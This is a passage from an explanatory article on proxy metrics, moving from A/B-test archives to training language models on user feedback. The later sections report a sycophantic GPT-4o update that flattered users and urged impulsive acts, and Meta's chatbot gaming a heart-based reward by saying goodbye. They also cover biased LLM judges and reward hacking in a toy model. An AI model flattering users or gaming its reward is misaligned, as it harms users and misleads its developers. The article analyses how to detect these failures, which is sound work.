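With unlimited experiments, the last method would rank every pair correctly, while the plain correlation would rank only 91% correctly. With 262 experiments, the order of the methods by accuracy is nearly reversed. When Provenzano set the shared error to zero in the simulation, the plain correlation's accuracy fell from 82% to 60%, below that of both methods that subtract the error. Most of its advantage had therefore come from the shared error.

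The simulation takes the link between customer-level association and true alignment from the archive, so it can't confirm that the link is real. Provenzano ran a more independent test on real experiments. He ranked the candidates on half of the experiments, then used each candidate to decide launches in the other half, measuring the profit gain on customers whose data hadn't informed the launch decision. He repeated this with 67 random divisions of the archive. The average rank correlation with the realised gains was about 0.30 for the scores based on customer-level association, 0.25 for the plain correlation, 0.21 for the slope after subtraction, and about 0.12 for the two most heavily corrected scores.

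None of these differences from the plain correlation was statistically significant, though their order closely matched the simulation. When the same customers were used both to decide on launches and to measure the gain, the plain correlation's score rose from 0.25 to 0.56. So even if it is reasonable to use shared error to choose a proxy, as the study argues, the check on that choice has to exclude it.

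The evidence is weaker than one would expect from 262 experiments and 69 candidates. A few experiments with large effects dominated the comparisons, so for the median candidate the archive provided only about as much information as ten equally influential experiments would. The candidates also overlap. With only the 14 single metrics, the correlation falls from 0.65 to 0.50, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.90.

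Correction wins when the archive is large enough and the true objective is reliable enough. Provenzano simulated archives of five sizes, from 20 to 1,000 experiments, and recorded the smallest at which the slope after subtraction ranked candidates better than the plain correlation:

| Reliability of the true objective | Experiments needed |
| --- | --- |
| 0.10 | more than 1,000 |
| 0.37 | 1,000 |
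| 0.60 | 262 |
| 0.95 | 50 |

Provenzano places three published archives on this map by size: the 123 Netflix tests of Chou and colleagues, the 307 Google tests, and 200 Netflix tests that other researchers used to audit the surrogate index. None of the three publications includes a reliability figure. He calculates that reliability was above 0.97 in the simulations of Bibaut and colleagues, which favoured correction.

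These thresholds also assume that the shared error is as informative as it was at Zalando. At a company whose treatments often trade one good outcome for another, as clickbait does, the candidates with the strongest customer-level association may be the worst. Subtraction would then improve the ranking as well as the estimate. Provenzano recommends that companies run the split-half comparison on their own archive before deciding how much to correct.

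### A good ranking can still have the wrong sign

The dispute is about which of several proxies is best, but shared error is a much bigger problem when checking whether a particular proxy is backwards. Suppose the example with A and B also has a candidate C, with a true-effect covariance of −0.2 and a shared error of 0.3, giving a measured covariance of +0.1. The uncorrected ranking correctly puts C last, but the positive covariance makes C look mildly useful when maximising it would do harm.

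If a company has only candidates like C, even a perfect ranking will select the least harmful of them, and the company will launch treatments that reduce its true objective. The company therefore needs to correct for the shared error, even if doing so makes the ranking noisier, because that error shifts every candidate's covariance and can change its sign.

Zalando's data provide little evidence about backwards proxies. Provenzano's split-half agreement was positive for all 69 candidates, so none appeared backwards. He also warns that the measure is too noisy to support interpreting individual values.

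A company can use one method to rank its candidate proxies and another to check their signs. It can rank them with the plain correlation or the mild correction if its own archive favours those methods. For the top few, it can then estimate the covariance of true effects, with a confidence interval, by subtraction or split halves. Ideally, it should use experiments that weren't part of the ranking, since the winner of a noisy ranking was probably lucky. If the interval includes zero, the sign is still uncertain, however high the proxy ranked.

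### Blending a proxy with the true objective

Sometimes a company can observe the true objective by the end of an experiment but can't measure it precisely. A subscription service, for example, knows who has cancelled, but most changes to its recommendations affect cancellations too little to detect. In *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026), the launch decision depends on a weighted average of the two measured effects:

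blended effect = a × (effect on the proxy) + (1 − a) × (effect on the true objective)

The company launches a treatment if the blended effect is significantly above zero. Chou looks for the weights that bring the largest average gain in the true objective. If the experiments are large enough and the best weights are all positive, they are approximately proportional to

[ Σ + (1 + z²) × 2Ω / m ]⁻¹ Γ

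Here Σ contains the variances and covariances of the true effects, and Ω contains those of the two metrics among users. Γ lists the covariance of each metric's true effect with that of the true objective, so the true objective's own entry is its variance. The significance threshold is z, and m is again the number of users per arm. The term with Ω penalises metrics that are noisy for an experiment of that size. As m grows, this term vanishes and all the weight goes to the true objective.

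In Chou's baseline simulation, the true effects on the proxy have a correlation of 0.8 with the true effects on the north star. With the simulation's parameters, the formula puts 93% of the weight on the proxy when each arm has 1,000 users, 37% at 5,000 and 11% at 20,000. Effects on the proxy are typically ten times as large as effects on the north star, so even a small weight gives the proxy considerable influence.

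Chou also recommends that a company divide its users among more, smaller experiments when the proxy is good, and fewer, larger ones when it is poor. In his simulations, blending the two metrics could bring considerably larger gains than using either alone. The formula assumes that true effects are normally distributed around zero, but he reports that the main results also hold when very large effects are more common.

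The weights require estimates of Σ and Γ from past experiments, which Chou suggests obtaining with the methods of Bibaut and Tripuraneni and their colleagues. Blending therefore depends on past experiments showing how the proxy's true effects relate to the true objective. If they show that clicks rank options backwards, as in the clickbait example, the formula gives clicks a negative weight. Chou's procedure then drops clicks and decides using only the true objective.

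## Language models trained on user reactions and learned rewards

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trained and tested the update.

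OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a user's message, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour answers that agree with them.

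Most signals looked good before the release. The model did well on offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI judges A/B tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so the same kind of user reaction helped to train the model and to approve it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reactions over the testers' doubts.

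This account shows that OpenAI trusted a proxy too far, but it doesn't establish that the proxy ranked the models backwards. The A/B test compared the old and new versions of the model, and OpenAI reports no long-term outcome for either. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. However, it reached that view within days, from early usage and feedback, not by measuring whether people were better off. If we accept OpenAI's verdict as a label, as Bing's analysts labelled their experiments, the test favoured the wrong model. But we can't conclude from one pair of models that thumbs ratings generally rank models backwards. The update also combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, so we can't tell how much of the harm came from the ratings.

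### Hearts and retention at Meta

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives many more figures for a similar signal. Users of Meta's chatbot can attach a heart, called a Love Reaction, to an answer they like, but only about 0.1% of messages get one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict how likely an answer is to receive a heart, then used its predictions to train the chatbot.

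They report two correlations, and neither compares hearts with retention across versions of the chatbot:

| Comparison | Across | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hearts on a user's first day, and whether the user is active 8 to 14 days later | users | 10 percentage points more hearts go with 8% higher odds of staying |
| Hearts the reward model predicts, and hearts users give | 10 model versions | correlation of +0.95 |
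| Hearts users give, and retention | model versions | not reported |

The +0.95 correlation is at the arm level, but both measures are forms of the proxy. Meta can therefore predict from 10,000 test prompts which version will get more hearts, but the correlation doesn't show whether that version keeps more users.

Han and colleagues report retention only in the comparison across users. They adjusted for how much people used the chatbot on their first day, and they take the result to justify using hearts as the main user signal. But people who enjoy talking to a chatbot will tend both to give hearts and to come back, whichever version they get. Concluding that a version that gets more hearts will retain more users is the same inference from people to arms that failed for the three messages.

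Next, they randomly assigned users to one of three versions, which differed only in how much weight the predicted hearts had in training:

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts, compared with baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score, compared with baseline | – | −4% | −16% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

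The hearts come from the live test, and the helpfulness score from a separate reward model that Meta trained on expert annotators' preferences.

The gain of 28% is convincing, but the gain of 9.7% is doubtful. With a million prompts per version, its p-value is 0.034 if every prompt is independent. However, Meta randomised users, and one user can send many prompts. If correlation between a user's prompts raises the variance by only 17%, the result is no longer significant at the 5% level.

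The chatbot learned to get hearts by saying goodbye. People often give a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the aggressive one sometimes said goodbye in every message. In one example, it responds to a user's greeting by saying that it was nice chatting.

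A chatbot that keeps ending conversations could plausibly lose users while receiving more hearts. Han and colleagues mention a possible conflict with long-term engagement, but they don't report retention for the three versions, so this isn't a measured reversal either.

Even if the comparison across users were causal, it would justify little optimism. The aggressive version raised the share of messages with a heart from 0.1% to 0.128%. If each 10-percentage-point increase in that share raised the odds of retention by 8%, this increase of 0.028 points would raise them by about 0.02%. If half of all users normally stay, a test would need more than a billion users per version to detect such a gain. A very small loss from shorter conversations would outweigh it.

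Meta had already run A/B tests on the ten earlier versions. If it also measured retention in those tests, it could correlate the effects on hearts with the effects on retention, after removing their shared error. The result would fill in the missing third row of the first table.

### Answers as arms

When a company chooses between versions of a model, the versions are the arms. During training, the model learns which of many possible answers to give to each prompt, so the arms are the possible answers to one prompt. The relevant correlation is then between the proxy and quality among those answers.

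A correlation pooled over all prompts can be misleading, because some prompts are easier than others. In this invented example, a model answers an easy question and a hard one, and gives a plain or a flattering answer with equal probability:

| Prompt | Answer | Quality | User rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy question | Plain | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Easy question | Flattering | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Hard question | Plain | 0.3 | 0.2 |
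| Hard question | Flattering | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The correlation between quality and rating is +0.95 across all four answers but −1 within each prompt. Training on the ratings makes every answer flattering, which raises the average rating from 0.55 to 0.60 and lowers average quality from 0.55 to 0.50.

The law of total covariance, with prompts as the groups, splits the covariance into +0.09 between prompts and −0.0025 within them. Only the comparison within prompts matters, because a model can't choose which prompts it receives. In the three-message example, the comparison between groups was the useful one because the groups were the arms.

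Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula that explains why. Companies usually train against a reward model with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The ideal result of that training is

new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp( proxy / β )

where β sets the strength of the penalty and the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. Adding a constant to the proxy of every answer to one prompt multiplies all of that prompt's terms by the same factor, which cancels out. So if we subtract 0.6 from both ratings for the easy question, training produces exactly the same model. But the pooled correlation drops from +0.95 to −0.16.

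Many reward models learn from people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. Those choices can't determine how scores compare across prompts, so a correlation pooled across prompts depends partly on score differences the data don't determine. Hearts and thumbs ratings cause a different problem, because each user rates a single answer. At Meta, hearts cluster in companionship, recommendations and personal writing. A reward model can therefore predict some hearts from the prompt alone, which makes it look more accurate without helping it choose an answer.

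Pooled and within-prompt correlations also differ in real reward models. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published method for stopping reward models from favouring long answers. On a standard set of prompts, the method reduced the average size of the pooled correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across five reward models. But within prompts, four of the five ended up favouring shorter answers, and in three of those the correlation was stronger than before the correction. These figures concern only length, so they don't show whether the rewards favoured better or worse answers.

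An analyst can check a reward model by sampling several answers to each prompt, having experts grade them, and correlating the model's scores with the grades after subtracting each prompt's average from both. Counting how often the reward model picks the better of two answers to the same prompt also avoids the pooling problem, but it ignores the size of the scores, which affects training according to the formula. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which the reward model that scored highest on a popular benchmark based on such counts produced the weakest trained model.

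### Judges that rank models

Developers often compare models by asking another language model, called an LLM judge, which of two answers is better. A judge can be right about most pairs of answers and still rank the models wrongly if its mistakes favour the worse model.

Suppose people prefer model S to model T in 55% of comparisons. One judge is right 70% of the time, and its mistakes are random. It picks S in 52% of comparisons (0.55 × 0.7 + 0.45 × 0.3), so with enough comparisons it ranks the two correctly. Another judge is right 90% of the time, but all its mistakes favour T. It picks S in 45% of comparisons (0.55 − 0.10), so it ranks T first however many comparisons it makes.

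*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) tested 48 judges on 63 models. It compared each judge's ranking of the models with the ranking from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers. It measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order. The best judge scored 0.83, so it ordered about 91% of pairs as people did.

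Judges that did better on a benchmark of single answers weren't always better at ranking models. Many judges also shared the same biases. People ranked one version of GPT-4 27th, but its median rank among the judges was 38th. Most judges also overrated Athene-70B, and many ranked it first.

A judge's bias towards one kind of system can reverse a comparison between two kinds, although *JuStRank* doesn't report a judge that reverses the whole ranking. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) describes such a reversal in web search, where developers use LLM judges to rate the relevance of results. Some of the systems under test used a language model to order the results. Others, called oracle rankers, were better by human judgement, but the LLM judges put every system that used a language model above them.

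Newer judges vary widely. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, gave five judges 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons covering nine models. They used Cohen's kappa to measure how well the judges agreed with individual votes, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Nine models form 36 pairs, and random guessing would order about 18 of them correctly.

| Judge | Agreement with individual votes (kappa) | Pairs of models in the human order |
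| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 30 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 30 of 36 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 21 of 36 |

Two of these judges often disagreed with individual votes but ranked the models almost perfectly. This would be expected if many of the disagreements were noise, either in the judges' verdicts or in the votes, since each vote is one person's opinion. None of the judges was accurate on single answers but wrong about how the models ranked.

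Collecting more verdicts from a judge removes noise but not bias. Han and Kim looked at 23 pairs in which people clearly preferred one model, and drew samples of up to 100 verdicts per pair. For 16 of these pairs, Luna's verdicts didn't reliably favour the model people preferred at any sample size. Adding a second judge doesn't always help either. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs, including the one both got wrong.

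The standard itself is also flawed, because a vote on Chatbot Arena is a quick reaction, much like the side-by-side preferences that OpenAI collected. A judge that agrees with voters is only matching another proxy. If voters had liked the sycophantic GPT-4o as much as OpenAI's test users seemed to, a judge that perfectly reproduced their votes would have ranked it above its predecessor.

### Wrong from the start, or only later

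A proxy can favour worse answers from the first step of training, or it can improve a model for a while and then make it worse. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, shows both with a model small enough to calculate exactly. It is an illustration, not an experiment with a language model. The model has one prompt and five possible answers:

| Answer | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
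| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

In this field, "true reward" means the true objective. Proxy A scores the three common answers almost correctly and overrates the two rare ones. Proxy B scores every answer almost correctly except the most common one, which is worthless but gets the highest score.

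Wahi applies the training formula above, with λ = 1/β as the strength of training. The table is derived from the same numbers. "Current correlation" is the correlation between proxy A and true reward among the answers the model gives at that point.

| λ | Average proxy A | True reward with A | Current correlation with A | True reward with B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.31 | +0.93 | 0.31 |
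| 2 | 0.53 | 0.51 | +0.80 | 0.26 |
| 6 | 0.79 | 0.67 | +0.01 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.62 | −0.65 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 0.92 | 0.40 | −0.99 | 0.09 |

With proxy A, training first replaces answer a with answers b and c, and true reward more than doubles. Once c is common, training can raise the proxy further only by replacing c with d and e, which lowers true reward. Researchers call this decline over-optimisation. It begins when the current correlation between the proxy and true reward reaches zero, as expected from the covariance argument for the push notifications.

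With proxy B, the correlation at the start is −0.43 and true reward falls immediately.

Limiting training works for proxy A, since stopping at λ = 6 gives nearly the best result available on this path, but for proxy B it is best not to train at all. Wahi also tests a restricted form of training that can't concentrate on a single rare answer, as a rough stand-in for changing a model's instructions instead of the model itself. The restriction keeps true reward at 0.60 with proxy A, but it doesn't help with proxy B, where the overrated answer is already common and true reward falls to 0.04.

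Developers can also optimise a proxy without training, by sampling several answers and showing the user the one with the highest proxy score. With proxy A, the highest-scoring of eight answers has an average true reward of 0.68. The highest-scoring of 100 averages only 0.29, slightly less than a single answer chosen without the proxy.

Laidlaw and colleagues' definition requires a positive correlation under a base policy, so it covers proxy A (+0.93) but not proxy B. Proxy A is also hackable in their sense, because a policy that maximises it always gives answer e, which has a true reward of 0.10, below the base policy's 0.31.

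They deliberately exclude proxies that start out negatively correlated with the true reward. Maximising the exact opposite of the true reward would also do harm, but they don't count this as reward hacking because the measure was never a reasonable proxy.

However, their correlation is pooled over all the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. For a chatbot, the situation is the prompt and the action is the answer. The user ratings in the flattery example therefore count as a correlated proxy, with a correlation of +0.95, even though training on them does harm from the first step. A developer can't tell from a positive pooled correlation which of the two failures to expect.

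Pan and colleagues reported in 2022 that a positive correlation between proxy and true reward doesn't prevent reward hacking, and Laidlaw and colleagues later built on their simulated environments. In the newer paper, the two rewards were positively correlated under the base policy in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood-glucose control, and in training a language model from human feedback. In all four, the correlation broke down when a program optimised the proxy, and true reward fell below that of the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a suitable penalty for moving away from the base policy gives a lower bound on the change in true reward, and that the stronger the correlation, the weaker the penalty needs to be. In the flattery example, such a bound can't guarantee any improvement, because every move towards higher ratings lowers quality.

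### Checking before and during training

A sign check before training can catch proxy B and the flattery example. It needs several answers to each prompt from the model the company is about to train, and an independent measure of their quality. If the correlation between proxy and quality within prompts is clearly negative, the company shouldn't train on that proxy at all.

Proxy A would also pass this check. The answers that later cause the damage make up only 4% of what the model writes before training, so they barely affect the correlation. Answer e has a 61% chance of not appearing in a sample of 100 answers, but by λ = 20 it makes up a third of all answers.

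A developer can preview this problem before training by sampling many answers and picking the one the proxy scores highest. With proxy A, true reward peaks at eight answers and then declines, which would be a reason to avoid heavy optimisation. But this check works only for answers that the starting model sometimes produces. If the model produces an answer once in a billion attempts, no practical sample will contain it, but training in many small steps can still make it common.

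A larger or better test set doesn't solve this if its answers stay fixed. Lamparth and colleagues prove this for developers who edit a reward model to remove a bias. They construct four starting models for which everything on a fixed test set is identical, including the true reward of every answer. After training, the edit is a clean success with one starting model but lowers the true reward with another. No score from that test set can distinguish these cases, because training moves each model towards different answers.

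They also trained a small Llama model with a reward that penalised long answers. As the penalty increased, the average answer shortened from 204 to 170 tokens (pieces of words), as intended, and the score on a multiple-choice test didn't change. But the model expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. The same training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy on those questions. A developer who checked only length and the multiple-choice test would have judged the penalty a success.

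A length penalty might also encourage sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues collected 14,375 answers that eight models gave to people whom other Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter on average, after adjusting for model and prompt. But measured sycophancy didn't change significantly in the training experiment.

So a developer needs to repeat the check during training, each time with new answers from the current model. For proxy A, the repeated checks would show the correlation falling from +0.80 at λ = 2 to about zero at λ = 6, in time for the developer to stop training. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing with at least two different starting models and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness.

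The repeated check still requires a measure of quality that is available quickly. Each of Meta's training runs took one to two days, but its retention measure takes two weeks, which is too long to use between training steps. Expert grades are fast enough, but they are another proxy. To find out whether higher grades go with higher retention, a company has to compare the two across versions it has already released.
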